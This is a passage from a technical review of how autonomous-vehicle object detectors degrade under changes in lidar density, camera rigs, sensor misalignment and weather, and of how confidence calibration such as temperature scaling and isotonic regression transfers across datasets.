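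Waymo's main lidar spreads 64 beams over 20°, with an average of 2,258 points per beam, while the nuScenes lidar spreads 32 beams over 40°, with 1,084 points per beam (Wei, Wei and colleagues, 2022, *LiDAR Distillation*). If the beams were evenly spaced, they would be 0.31° apart on Waymo and 1.25° apart on nuScenes, and the rear of a car 1.5 m high and 1.8 m wide, 30 m away, would get about 200 points from the Waymo lidar and about 24 from the nuScenes one. Wang and colleagues counted the points inside labelled boxes and found about ten times as many per car in Waymo as in nuScenes. Waymo's four short-range lidars probably supply some of the extra points.

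The loss is worst at long range. On their own datasets, the nuScenes detector's AP for cars fell from 42.8 within 30 m to 4.1 between 30 and 50 m, and the Waymo detector's fell from 87.2 to 68.8. Beam count alone can be misleading. Argoverse's 64 beams come from two stacked 32-beam lidars and lie in close pairs, which Wang and colleagues suspect is why AP there fell to 6.9 beyond 50 m.

Mounting height changes which surfaces the beams hit. A beam that points 2° downwards from a lidar 2 m above the road hits a car 30 m away at a height of about 95 cm. If the lidar is mounted 1 m lower, the same beam hits the road just in front of the car. Height also changes the road's coordinates in the network's input, so Zhang and colleagues shifted all their datasets to a common ground level before comparing detectors.

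### Why detectors depend on density

Many detectors divide the space around the vehicle into small cells, called voxels, and learn which patterns of filled cells indicate a car. In several of the cross-dataset tests, the cells were 10 cm wide and 15 cm high. At 30 m, neighbouring Waymo beams are about 16 cm apart, so points from the rear of a car fill nearly every layer of cells. The nuScenes beams are about 65 cm apart at that distance and fill one layer in four. A car 15 m from the nuScenes lidar has the same vertical gaps between points as a car 60 m from Waymo's, so a detector trained on Waymo data has been trained on such gaps only in distant cars.

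Detectors that work on individual points have a similar problem because they compute each point's features from its neighbours. PointRCNN resamples its input so that every scene and every candidate box has the same number of points. Wang and colleagues note that neither resampling nor voxels can fully remove the differences between lidars. Resampling can't add points in the gaps between the beams.

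### One drive, two lidars

Public datasets differ in their streets and labelling rules as well as their lidars, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the lidar. *LiDAR-CS Dataset* (2023) avoids this problem by simulating the same scenes with six different lidars. *ParisLuco3D* (Sanchez, Soum-Fontez and colleagues, 2023) provides new recordings that make it easier to score models trained on differently labelled datasets.

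The cleanest test on real roads comes from Bosch. In *Understanding the Domain Gap in LiDAR Object Detection Networks*, Richter, Faion and colleagues (2022) used a car with 64-beam and 32-beam lidars in alternating positions on its roof, all recording at once. The car drove 7,800 km through 33 cities in six European countries, and the study used about 13,100 labelled frames. The team trained one PIXOR-style detector on data from each kind of lidar, starting from identical weights, and tested both detectors on both kinds of data.

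The published AP figures are only relative, so the table sets the worst combination to 100 and derives the others from the reported percentages. The last column gives the average number of points an object needed before the detector found it half the time.

| Trained on | Tested on | Relative AP | Points needed for 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 beams | 64 beams | 125 | 62 |
| 32 beams | 64 beams | about 117 | 72 |
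| 32 beams | 32 beams | 106 | 70 |
| 64 beams | 32 beams | 100 | 98 |

AP was higher when the detector ran on the 64-beam lidar, whichever lidar supplied the training data. This supports Wang and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from messier evidence, that sensor quality matters more in testing than in training. Their detector trained on nuScenes had a bird's-eye-view AP of 89.0 on Lyft but only 73.4 on nuScenes itself.

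In Richter and colleagues' tests, training on a different lidar from the one used in testing lowered the detection score by 6 or 7%, whether the training lidar was the denser or the sparser one. Dense training data did not make up for a sparse sensor. On 32-beam data, the detector trained with 64 beams needed 98 points on an object to find it half the time, while the one trained with 32 beams needed 70. The 6% loss is small next to the drop from 38.1 to 21.6 between Waymo and nuScenes, although the two comparisons use different detectors and scoring. Richter and colleagues' car also carried several lidars of each kind, so even its sparse data were fairly rich.

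Richter and colleagues' recall figures show that the mismatched detector missed more objects, but D-ECE leaves out missed objects, and the study did not measure confidence. Without the detector's scores, we can't tell whether it failed to box these objects or boxed them correctly with scores below the cut-off. In the second case, the detector would be underconfident. That is safer for planning software than confident boxes around nothing, but still dangerous if the planner ignores weak detections.

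### Removing beams from a recording

Another way to keep the scene and its labels the same is to delete part of the lidar data. Wei and colleagues trained PointPillars, a detector that groups points into vertical columns, on 64-beam KITTI data, then tested it on KITTI scenes from which they had removed beams. In some tests they also removed every second point along the remaining beams.

They compared this detector with one trained on equally thinned data, and with their full method, LiDAR Distillation. The method starts with a teacher, a detector trained on all 64 beams. A student detector of the same design starts from the teacher's weights and is trained on the thinned version of each scene. It learns to predict the labels and to reproduce the teacher's internal bird's-eye-view features in regions that may contain objects. To get from 64 beams to 16, Wei and colleagues first train a 32-beam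 student, which then becomes the teacher for the 16-beam one. The method doesn't slow down the finished detector. The table gives 3D AP for moderately difficult cars.

| Test data | Trained on 64 beams | Trained on thinned data | LiDAR Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 beams | 65.9 | 67.0 | 70.2 |
| 32 beams, half the points per beam | 57.8 | 63.0 | 67.0 |
| 16 beams | 47.5 | 57.8 | 59.9 |
| 16 beams, half the points per beam | 38.8 | 51.2 | 55.2 |

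A detector trained on 64-beam lidar scored ten points lower on 16 beams with all their points than on 32 beams with half their points. Both versions keep a quarter of the original lidar points, so the vertical gaps between beams seem to hurt more than the thinning along each beam. Matching the training data to the test data helped most when the two differed most.

Wei and colleagues tried filling in the missing lidar beams by interpolation and with a small network. At 32 beams these methods scored 54.6 and 62.6, lower than the 65.9 with no correction, because the added points distorted the shapes of objects. ST3D, which retrains a detector on its own confident predictions, also made the scores worse in all four tests. This suggests that those predictions were poor training labels, which could have been because some were wrong or because they left out many cars with few lidar points.

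For a move between real datasets, Wei and colleagues thinned Waymo to the density of nuScenes. The 32 beams of nuScenes cover twice the vertical angle of Waymo's main lidar, so the equivalent density is

$$B'=\frac{20^\circ}{40^\circ}\times 32=16 \text{ beams},$$

with half as many points in each. SECOND's 3D AP on nuScenes rose from 17.2 to 22.9, and PV-RCNN's from 21.5 to 25.6. The price was a drop from 54.0 to 40.0 for SECOND on the original Waymo data, so the result is a detector for one kind of lidar.

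Wei and colleagues conclude that lidar point density is the key factor in the gap between datasets, whereas Wang and colleagues had named car size. They studied different pairs of datasets. Cars are similar in size in Waymo and nuScenes, and resizing the training cars raised the AP of SECOND, trained on Waymo and tested on nuScenes, by only 1.3 points. Between KITTI and nuScenes, both the cars and the lidar change. PointPillars, trained on KITTI and tested on nuScenes, scored 1.1 with no correction, 5.3 with resized cars, and 9.3 with resizing, self-training and distillation together, which is still too low for driving.

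Wei and colleagues pretrained PointPillars on Waymo with their method, then continued training it on 10% of the nuScenes labels. It scored 28.7, compared with 13.8 for the same detector trained on those labels alone.

Newer work has not settled how best to prepare for an unfamiliar lidar. *Robust LIDAR Sensor-to-Sensor Domain Generalization via Accumulated-Point Scene Completion* (2026) applies a related idea to semantic segmentation, using points accumulated over time to train the network. That network did slightly worse than an ordinary segmentation network when transferred to or from KITTI. 3DLabelProp, a competing method that alters the input point cloud, generalised better overall.

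LiDAR Distillation reports only AP, so its results don't show whether the detectors became less confident as the number of beams fell. Wei and colleagues had labelled scenes at each beam density, so they could have computed D-ECE from the same outputs.

### From a taxi to a bus

Companies often put their driving software on another vehicle without changing the country or the labelling rules. Tanaka, Tan and Yamashita (2025), in *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection*, studied this case at TIER IV, a Japanese self-driving company. The company's robotaxi has a 128-beam lidar on the roof and several 16-beam ones around it. A roof lidar on a bus would leave large blind spots beside and behind the vehicle, so the company's robobus has 40-beam and 64-beam lidars at the front, rear and front corners. Both vehicles recorded data in Japanese cities and suburbs.

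Tanaka and colleagues scored CenterPoint by mAP, the average of AP over five object classes. On robobus data, the detector trained on taxi data scored 53.1 and the one trained on bus data scored 62.0. Further training on 10% of the robobus data raised the taxi detector's score to 61.8. Further training on robobus data with pseudo-labels from a larger, separate detector instead lowered the taxi detector's score slightly, from 53.1 to 52.0.

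The loss was much larger for buses than for cars. On robobus data, the taxi detector scored 72.0 for cars, close to the 75.0 of a detector trained on both vehicles. For buses it scored only 36.4, against 86.6 for the detector trained on both. The lidar layout may not be the only reason, because the taxi recordings were probably a poor source of training examples for buses. Even on the taxi's own test data, a detector trained only on taxi recordings scored 49.7 for buses, and adding the robobus recordings raised this to 66.4.

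Tanaka and colleagues didn't measure confidence either, so it is unknown whether the taxi detector's confidence in its bus detections fell along with its AP for buses.

### How a camera rig enters the depth estimate

A camera doesn't measure distance, so a network has to infer it. An object of height $H$ at distance $Z$ appears $h=fH/Z$ pixels tall, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. A network that has learned how tall cars are can turn this around and estimate $Z=fH/h$. A second cue is the road. A point on flat ground appears below the horizon by a number of pixels that depends on the camera's height $h_c$:

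$$Z=\frac{f\,h_c}{v-c_y},$$

where $v$ is the pixel's row and $c_y$ the row of the horizon for a level camera.

A typical bird's-eye-view detector estimates a depth for each part of each image. It then uses the known position, angle and focal length of every camera to place the image features on a common grid of the ground, where it finds objects. Engineers can adapt the placement to a new rig by entering the new camera parameters, but the depth estimate relies on learned image patterns and may still be fitted to the old rig.

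Suppose a network learned depth from cameras with an 80° field of view and images 1,600 pixels wide, so that the focal length $f$ is about 953 pixels. If 60° cameras replace them, $f$ rises to about 1,386, and a car 30 m away appears as large as a car 20.6 m away used to. The ground cue, which is where the car meets the road in the image, gives the same wrong distance. If the original cameras are instead raised from 1.6 m to 2.5 m, the two cues conflict, because the ground cue puts the car at 19.2 m while its apparent size still indicates 30 m.

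The number of cameras matters too. A rig with fewer cameras needs wider-angle lenses to cover the full circle, and these have shorter focal lengths. Changing the number of cameras also changes where the images overlap and where their edges cut through cars.

### Testing one rig on another

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *UniDrive*, measured these effects in CARLA, a driving simulator. They drove the same routes with eight camera rigs, produced 20,000 frames for each, and trained the camera-only version of a detector called BEVFusion. The table shows results for a detector trained on a rig of six 80° cameras. The second column is a calculation of how far away a car at 30 m would appear if the detector judged distance by apparent size and still assumed 80° cameras.

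| Rig in use | Apparent distance of a car at 30 m | mAP, BEVFusion | mAP, with UniDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rig | 30.0 m | 66.7 | 69.4 |
| Six 80° cameras, placed differently | 30.0 m | 63.3 | 66.2 |
| Five 75° cameras | 27.4 m | 30.4 | 65.2 |
| Six 70° cameras | 25.0 m | 16.4 | 68.9 |
| Four 95° cameras | 39.0 m | 3.8 | 55.9 |
| Six 60° cameras | 20.6 m | 1.8 | 59.6 |
| Eight 50° cameras | 16.7 m | 0.4 | 61.2 |

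BEVFusion's score falls steadily as the implied depth error grows, but drops only slightly when the cameras move and their focal length stays the same. Results from another pair of rigs are consistent with this explanation. A detector trained on the nuScenes rig, which has five 70° cameras and one 110° camera, scored 63.9 on that rig and 67.5 on a rig of six 70° cameras. In a separate test of camera height, Li and colleagues trained with cameras at 1.6 m and tested at 1.4, 1.8 and 2.5 m, and BEVFusion's score fell by more than 10%.

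UniDrive converts the images from any camera rig into those of a fixed set of virtual cameras before detection. It assumes that each virtual pixel shows a point on the ground or, if that point would be too far away, a point on a distant curved surface. It then calculates where this point would appear in the real cameras and copies the colour from there, blending the images if several cameras cover it. Li and colleagues search for the virtual cameras that minimise the angular error of this conversion at the corners of labelled 3D boxes, summed over the rigs that will share the detector.

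With UniDrive, the lowest score among the published combinations was 53.6, and the height change lowered the score by only 3%. The conversion assumes flat ground, so the virtual images distort anything above it, such as the upper part of a nearby car. This may be why UniDrive lowered the scores of some detectors on their own rigs, for example from 69.3 to 64.6 for six 60° cameras. Li and colleagues tested only one detector and only in simulation. The search uses the rigs that share the detector, so the results are probably little help in predicting performance on a rig left out of the search.

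*Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (2025) tests a change in camera positions that a car maker might face. Its dataset, CamShift, was made with the same simulator and records every scene simultaneously from the camera positions of an SUV and a subcompact car. The paper uses simulation because no existing dataset, real or simulated, had simultaneous recordings from two types of vehicle.

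Li and colleagues report mAP but no calibration measure, and an mAP of 1.8 doesn't show whether the detector was confident. If it returned 100 boxes, each 9 m too close, AP would be close to zero whether every confidence was 0.9 or 0.05, but D-ECE would be 0.90 in the first case and 0.05 in the second. High confidence is plausible after a change of focal length, because the car's image is an ordinary image of a nearer car. After a change of camera height the cues conflict, which could in principle lower the confidence.

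### A lidar turned by a few degrees

Sensors can also change after training without anyone replacing them. Engineers measure each lidar's position and angle on the vehicle, and software uses this sensor alignment to convert the lidar's points into the vehicle's coordinates. If a knock turns the lidar by an angle $\alpha$ around the vertical axis (a yaw error), every point at distance $d$ shifts sideways by about $d\sin\alpha$. A car 100 m away then appears 87 cm out of place if the lidar has turned by half a degree, and 5.2 m out of place, more than the width of a lane, if it has turned by three degrees.

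Tahiraj, Wittal and Lienkamp (2026), in *FlowCalib*, compared four detectors from the nuScenes leaderboard that combine lidar and camera data. They rotated the lidar by 3° in one test and the camera by 3° in the opposite direction in another, so the misalignment between the two sensors was the same. Accuracy dropped markedly only when the lidar was rotated because, they explain, these detectors locate objects mainly from the lidar. They show the size of the drop only in a plot.

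Small errors also matter under strict scoring. A half-degree yaw error shifts the predicted box for a car 50 m ahead sideways by 44 cm. If the car is 1.79 m wide and the box is otherwise perfect, the IoU from above is about 0.61, below the 0.7 threshold. The same box passes the 2-metre centre rule. With a 3° error, boxes pass that rule only up to about 38 m.

The sensitivity test measured detection accuracy, so the effect on confidence again has to be inferred. A slightly rotated point cloud looks like an ordinary street, and training often includes randomly rotated scenes so that detectors work equally well in any direction. A lidar-only detector's confidence is therefore unlikely to drop much. Its boxes would fit the points it received but be in the wrong place relative to the vehicle, and recalibrating the confidences would not correct their positions.

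FlowCalib detects a misaligned lidar from the apparent motion of stationary objects. When the vehicle drives straight ahead, walls and parked cars should move straight backwards in its coordinates. With a 1° yaw error they also drift sideways, by about 17 cm for every 10 m driven. The method estimates how each point moves between scans, and a network then classifies whether the lidar is misaligned and around which axis. It needs no camera or other sensor. Tahiraj and colleagues trained it on nuScenes data with artificial errors of 0.5° to 5°, and removed moving objects using the dataset's labelled boxes. A car on the road would have to identify those objects by itself.

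## What do rain, fog, snow and darkness do to a detector's confidence?

Bad weather and darkness degrade the sensor signal itself, whereas a misaligned lidar still returns a sharp but slightly displaced picture of the street. Weather often degrades the lidar and the cameras at once.

Fog droplets scatter light out of its path. Meteorologists define visibility roughly as the distance at which a dark object keeps 5% of its contrast. At visibility $V$, an object at distance $d$ keeps about $e^{-3d/V}$ of its contrast in a camera image. A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so about $e^{-6d/V}$ of its return survives, assuming that fog weakens infrared light as much as visible light. With a visibility of 150 m, a car 30 m away keeps 55% of its contrast and 30% of its lidar return. With a visibility of 50 m, it keeps 17% and 3%.

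Droplets near the lidar also reflect part of each pulse back and create false points in front of the vehicle. If this echo is stronger than the echo from a car ahead, a lidar that records only the strongest echo misses the car. Snowflakes block pulses and return echoes too. A wet road reflects pulses away from the vehicle, so the lidar records fewer points from the ground.

Raindrops on the lens blur camera images, and wet asphalt reflects lights. Darkness hardly affects a lidar, which supplies its own light, but it makes camera images noisy because the camera collects less light. Low sun and oncoming headlights overexpose the images.

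### Missed cars and false cars

Weather can make a detector miss a car, leaving no box for it in the output. It can also make a detector report a car that isn't there, or misplace a real one, with high confidence. D-ECE accounts for the false and misplaced boxes but not the missed cars.

Suppose there are 100 cars on a foggy road. A detector that returns 40 boxes at confidence 0.9, of which 36 are correct, has a D-ECE of zero and misses 64 cars. A detector that returns 90 boxes at the same confidence, of which 54 are correct, has a D-ECE of 0.30 but misses only 46.

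The confidence cut-off can turn a low-confidence detection into a miss. If fog lowers the confidence of a correct box from 0.8 to 0.25, an evaluator who discards boxes below 0.3 no longer counts it. D-ECE may even fall, because the discarded box was underconfident. A stable D-ECE in bad weather can therefore mean either that confidence fell as much as precision did or that the cut-off removed the hardest cases. The accuracy error that Oksuz and colleagues use includes missed objects, so it is useful alongside any calibration error.

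### Confidence in simulated fog

*Bridging Precision and Confidence* (Munir, Khan and colleagues, 2023) trained Deformable DETR on clear Cityscapes images, then tested it on the 500 Cityscapes validation images with severe artificial fog added and on daylight images from BDD100K. It then retrained the detector with an extra loss intended to improve its calibration.

The loss sorts the boxes in each training batch into four groups, according to whether they are correct and whether their confidence is at least 0.5. It penalises boxes that are correct but unconfident ($t_{AN}$) or wrong but confident ($t_{IC}$), relative to boxes that are correct and confident ($t_{AC}$) or wrong and unconfident ($t_{IN}$):

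$$L=\log\left(1+\frac{t_{AN}+t_{IC}}{t_{AC}+t_{IN}}\right).$$

If 30 of 100 boxes are in the two bad groups, the loss is about 0.36. If training moves ten of these into the good groups, it falls to 0.22. The actual method replaces the counts with smooth functions of the confidences, because training needs a quantity that changes gradually. Like D-ECE, the loss does not count missed objects. The table gives D-ECE first and AP second.

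| Training | Cityscapes, clear | Cityscapes, simulated fog | BDD100K, daylight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13.8 / 26.8 | 19.5 / 17.3 | 11.7 / 10.2 |
| With the calibration loss | 9.9 / 26.8 | 12.5 / 17.7 | 10.6 / 11.0 |

Fog made the ordinary detector less accurate and raised its calibration error (D-ECE) to 19.5. On BDD100K it lost more accuracy than in fog, but its D-ECE was lower than in its training domain, so a large drop in accuracy doesn't imply a large rise in calibration error. D-ECE adds up the absolute gaps between confidence and precision, so the rise in fog doesn't show whether the detector was overconfident or underconfident.

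These results are now mainly of historical interest, because most of the miscalibration that the new losses were meant to fix came from a poorly trained detector. Kuzucu and colleagues pointed out that this line of work had used a training schedule designed for COCO, which has about 40 times as many training images as Cityscapes. When they trained Deformable DETR four times longer and on larger images, its D-ECE on clear Cityscapes images fell from 13.8 to 2.9 and its AP rose from 26.8 to 36.1.

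They then repeated the comparison with the better training and measured calibration error by scoring confidence against IoU. The table lists this error first and the accuracy error second, and lower is better for both. They fitted the isotonic regression on held-out clear images. The last column uses a mixture of artificial corruptions, such as blur and noise.

| Detector | Clear | Simulated fog | Mixed corruptions |
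|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR, uncorrected | 20.3 / 57.2 | 18.5 / 69.4 | 21.4 / 80.2 |
| With the loss of Munir and colleagues | 23.8 / 64.9 | 24.7 / 73.8 | 28.1 / 83.7 |
| With isotonic regression | 9.0 / 56.8 | 10.0 / 69.5 | 16.4 / 80.5 |

Munir and colleagues' training loss left the detector worse calibrated than no correction, both in clear weather and in fog. The comparison is a little unfair, because the loss targets precision rather than IoU. But it also did worse than isotonic regression on COCO under D-ECE, with an error of 9.8 against 1.3.

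In this test, fog raised the uncorrected detector's accuracy error by 12 points and slightly lowered its calibration error. Either its confidence fell along with the quality of its boxes, or it stopped reporting many of the cars in the fog. The published averages don't distinguish between these explanations.

Isotonic regression also helped less with individual boxes than the table suggests. Kuzucu and colleagues found that in fog it reduced the average gap between each box's confidence and its IoU only from 22.3 to 21.2. A function that maps old confidences to new ones can correct the average for all boxes with a confidence of 0.8, but it gives the same new confidence to those that fit well and those that fit badly.

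### Warnings for a whole image

Oksuz and colleagues tested recalibrated detectors on BDD100K images with artificial corruptions. These included blur and noise as well as fog, so the results don't isolate the effect of weather. For Faster R-CNN trained on nuImages, the localisation-aware calibration error fell from 9.5 on the original images to 7.2 on the corrupted ones, while the accuracy error rose from 73.1 to 83.0. A newer detector, ATSS, showed the same pattern. Part of the fall in calibration error may come from the rules of the test, which let detectors reject the most severely corrupted images without a penalty.

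The corruptions increased Faster R-CNN's accuracy error less than the change of dataset did. The error was 54.3 on nuImages, moving to BDD100K added 19 points, and the corruptions added another 10. BDD100K includes images taken at night and in bad weather, so some of those 19 points may come from real darkness and weather.

To decide which images to reject, Oksuz and colleagues gave each image one uncertainty score. They took the three most confident boxes, subtracted each confidence from 1, and averaged the results. Confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give a score of 0.2. In their tests with Faster R-CNN on everyday photographs, the score rose as the corruption became more severe, and AP fell as the score rose.

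On the driving task, the AUROC, which is the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a random driving image, was 97%. But the unfamiliar images contained none of the objects that the detector was trained to find, which makes them easier to recognise as unfamiliar than a street in the rain.

Such a score could detect fog heavy enough to hide everything. But it can't distinguish an empty road from one where the cars are hidden, because the detector returns no confident boxes in either case. It also doesn't reflect a missed pedestrian if three nearby cars are clearly visible.

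Disagreement between detectors is another possible warning. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tests five camera detectors on a stop sign, mainly in the CARLA simulator, with a qualitative check on recordings from a real vehicle. Fog and low sun affected the detectors most, and the effects grew with distance. When the models' probabilities for the sign are averaged, any probability below 0.2 counts as zero.

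Comparing several models makes a miss visible if some of them see the sign. Four models at 0.9 and one at zero give an average of 0.72 and a standard deviation of 0.36. If all five miss the sign, the average and the standard deviation are both zero, so the models show no disagreement at the most dangerous moment. Software that checks the average would detect a sign fading as the car approached it, but an empty roadside also gives an average of zero.

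### How a corruption benchmark works

*MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests detectors that combine lidar and cameras on nuScenes recordings altered in ten ways, each at three levels of severity. The scenes and labels stay the same, so any change in score comes from the altered signal. The paper uses altered recordings instead of datasets recorded in real bad weather because those datasets cover few scenarios and differ from nuScenes in other respects.

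The weather effects follow physical models where possible. For fog, a published simulation weakens the lidar returns to match a visibility of 300, 150 or 50 m, and the fog in the images uses the same settings. For snow, the software simulates opaque spheres scattered through the air and calculates how a wet road reflects the lidar pulses, at snowfall rates of 5, 35 and 70 mm per hour.

The darkness corruption is cruder and adds noise to the camera images, while the brightness corruption overexposes them. The other six corruptions remove lidar points, lidar beams or camera frames, blur the data, or misalign the sensors in time or position.

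Beemelmanns and colleagues tested five published detectors and divided each score on altered data by the score on the original data. The table gives these ratios, averaged over the three levels.

| Detector | Fog | Snow | Darkness | Brightness | All ten corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMT | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| SparseFusion | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| BEVFusion | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
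| TransFusion | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.80 |

Fog and snow affect both the cameras and the lidar, and they lower detection scores far more than darkness and brightness, which affect only the cameras. Beemelmanns and colleagues attribute the differences between the detectors to how they combine the two signals. DeepInteraction mixes them early and gives them equal weight, so damage to either one spreads. CMT keeps them separate for longer and was sometimes trained with one sensor withheld entirely. TransFusion makes its initial guesses from the lidar alone, and its score fell most when lidar beams were missing.

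The shares probably understate how many objects the detectors lost, because only half of the underlying nuScenes Detection Score is mAP. The other half measures how accurate the correctly matched boxes are in position, size, direction and other properties. CMT scores 72.9 on the original data, with an mAP of 70.3. If its mAP halved while the remaining boxes stayed as accurate as before, it would still keep 76% of its score.

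MultiCorrupt reports accuracy but not confidence, although *Query2Uncertainty* later used it to test recalibrated detectors. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) also reports only accuracy, using a newer set of nuScenes recordings with fog, snow or motion blur added to both sensors' data at matched severity.

### Real rain on a test road

For *Perception Characteristics Distance*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025) recorded 1,231 camera images as a car drove towards a parked red sedan and a dummy pedestrian on a test road in Virginia. They photographed these targets at distances between 4 and 250 m, in clear daylight, in rain by day, and in rain at night with and without streetlights. Towers sprayed water to create the rain. The paper gives its rate as 64 mm per hour in one place and as 20 and 40 mm per hour in another, but all of these are heavy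 rain.

They took five camera detectors, with no further training on these recordings, and kept only the most confident "car" or "person" box in each image. They multiplied its confidence by its IoU with the true box. For each detector they then estimated how the average of this score changes with distance, and how much it fluctuates. The perception characteristics distance is the farthest distance $x$ at which the score $y$ is likely enough to exceed a threshold:

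$$\text{PCD}=\max\{x : P(y>y_{\text{thres}})>p_{\text{thres}}\}.$$

Fluctuation in the score shortens this distance. If the average score at 60 m is 0.6, the score exceeds 0.5 in 84% of images when the standard deviation is 0.1, but in only 60% when it is 0.4. The table gives the distance for the sedan in metres, averaged over many combinations of the two thresholds.

| Detector | Clear day | Rainy day | Rainy night | Rainy night, streetlights |
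|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 105 | 57 | 4 | 5 |
| Grounding DINO | 93 | 87 | 30 | 34 |
| YOLOX | 73 | 52 | 24 | 32 |
| DyHead | 71 | 66 | 22 | 37 |
| GLIP | 60 | 43 | 37 | 34 |

Rain by day shortened the distance by 7 to 45%, and rain at night by 38 to 96%. The detector that did best in clear daylight did worst on a rainy night, so anyone choosing from a good-weather test would have picked the wrong one for rainy nights. Jiang and colleagues recorded no data on clear nights, so their results can't show how much of the loss was due to darkness alone.

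For the pedestrian, the distances were only 14 to 27 m even in clear daylight and 5 to 24 m on a rainy night. Streetlights helped four of the five detectors find the car but made all five worse at finding the pedestrian. The pedestrian dummy wore a plastic poncho in both wet and dry runs to keep the conditions comparable, which made it easier to detect.

These distances matter because a wet road also lengthens braking. Vassilev and colleagues calculate that a vehicle at 30 miles per hour with a reaction time of one second needs about 26 m to stop on dry asphalt and 51 m on wet asphalt with poor grip. On a rainy night, all five detectors had distances for the sedan below 51 m. With better grip, at a friction coefficient of 0.5, the same formula gives 32 m, and without streetlights only GLIP's distance was longer than that. The measure averages over strict and lenient thresholds, so a car may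 well detect an object earlier than these distances suggest.

The measure combines confidence with box quality and doesn't measure calibration error. A detector whose confidence fell exactly in line with its precision would be perfectly calibrated but still have a short distance. The study also can't count false car detections, because it considers only one box per image and every image has a real target.

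The published numbers allow a rough check on confidence for one detector, Deformable DETR. On the rainy night, it had an AP of 0.133 at an IoU threshold of 0.5, so it must have boxed the sedan correctly in roughly 13% of the images or more. Its average score over all images was only 0.021. Since each correct box had an IoU of at least 0.5, the average confidence of those boxes can't have been much above 0.3. In clear daylight, its average confidence over all images was at least 0.49. So its confidence fell even on cars it had found, and a planner with a cut-off of 0.4 would have discarded many of them.

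### Where simulated weather misleads

MultiCorrupt includes no rain, and its simulated darkness lowered the detectors' scores by at most 7%. The real rainy night in Virginia was far more damaging, but the two tests aren't directly comparable. The Virginia detectors had only a camera, while those in MultiCorrupt also had lidar, which works in the dark. The MultiCorrupt detectors were also trained on nuScenes, which includes real night and rain. Jiang and colleagues didn't train their detectors on either.

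Adding noise to an image leaves out much of what makes night driving hard for cameras, such as headlight glare and lamps reflected in a wet road. Simulations also tend to apply one effect at a time. Oksuz and colleagues, for instance, gave each image a single corruption, while a real storm can bring rain, darkness and a dirty lens together. Simulations therefore probably understate the loss for camera images.

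The severity levels can have the opposite effect. MultiCorrupt gives light fog and fog with 50 m visibility the same weight in its average, although dense fog is much rarer on most roads. Its snowfall levels include 70 mm per hour, which is an extreme storm. The average therefore doesn't reflect how often each condition occurs in a year of driving.

Labels also distort the results. Artificial fog leaves the clear-weather labels in place, even for cars that the fog has hidden. The nuScenes benchmark scores cars up to 50 m away. At a visibility of 50 m, a car at that distance keeps 5% of its contrast and about 0.25% of its lidar return, so the benchmark can penalize a detector for missing a car that neither the camera nor the lidar could pick up. Recordings of real fog have the opposite problem, because annotators may not label cars they can't see, and a detector that misses those cars isn't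 penalized. Jiang and colleagues avoided this for their two targets by locating them with satellite positioning.

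## Does a calibration fitted at home survive the move?

Recalibration is the simplest way to correct a detector's confidences because it leaves the network unchanged. But engineers usually fit it on labelled data from the source domain, so it then has to work in places and weather that the data didn't include.

An invented example shows how this can fail. Many detectors score each class separately and turn the raw score $z$ into a confidence with

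$$\hat{p}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}},$$

where $T$ is the temperature, or 1 if nobody has corrected the detector. A raw score of 4 gives a confidence of 98%. Suppose that boxes with this score are right 88% of the time at home. A temperature of 2 halves the score and gives 88%, so the detector is calibrated. In a new place, boxes with the same score are right only 62% of the time, which would take a temperature of 8. The home fit still gives 88%.

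The home fit helps here, reducing the gap from 36 points to 26. It would do harm in an easier place. If boxes with a score of 4 were right 95% of the time there, the uncorrected confidence would be off by 3 points and the corrected confidence by 7.

A calibration fitted at home still works in a new place if predicted boxes with a given score are correct as often as they were at home, even if the detector gives many more low scores and misses many more objects there.

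### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Even under the conditions it was fitted in, temperature scaling can't correct a confidence of 0.5, because a raw score of zero stays zero at any temperature. The KITTI-trained lidar detector of Feng and colleagues was overconfident below a confidence of about 0.7 and underconfident above it, and no single temperature can correct both errors.

Platt scaling adds a second number that shifts the scores:

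$$\hat{p}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(az+b)}}.$$

With $a=2$ and $b=-0.85$, a confidence of 0.5 becomes 0.30, 0.7 stays at 0.70 and 0.8 becomes 0.87. Temperature scaling is the special case with $b=0$ and $a=1/T$.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score should never get a lower confidence. It sorts the held-out boxes into groups by score and records how often each group is right. If boxes with scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 are right 40%, 55% and 50% of the time, the last two groups are out of order, so the fit merges them. If those two groups are equally large, both get a confidence of 52.5%. The result is a staircase that can follow any rising curve, but it needs enough boxes on every step.

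Feng and colleagues compared temperature scaling with isotonic regression on held-out KITTI scenes. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error of the object score from 0.109 to 0.041, and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.005. Feng and colleagues also used both methods to correct the error ranges of the boxes. Temperature scaling divides each stated variance by a fitted number. Isotonic regression maps stated probabilities to observed ones, so a range stated as 90% is treated as a 70% range if it contained the truth 70% of the time. The stated error then no longer has a bell shape, which Feng and colleagues consider a drawback because tracking software often uses Kalman filters, which assume that shape.

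They then applied the KITTI fits to nuScenes. The table gives the calibration error averaged over the detector's seven outputs.

| Correction | KITTI | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.159 | 0.218 |
| Temperature fitted on KITTI | 0.059 | 0.126 |
| Isotonic regression fitted on KITTI | 0.011 | 0.120 |

Both corrections removed over 40% of the error on nuScenes, and Feng and colleagues conclude that they generalise well. But isotonic regression had removed 93% of the error on KITTI, and the 0.120 it left on nuScenes is eleven times what it left on KITTI. Its advantage over temperature scaling also nearly disappeared on nuScenes, which suggests that much of the fine detail it had learned was specific to KITTI.

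### A camera detector and a lidar detector under corruption

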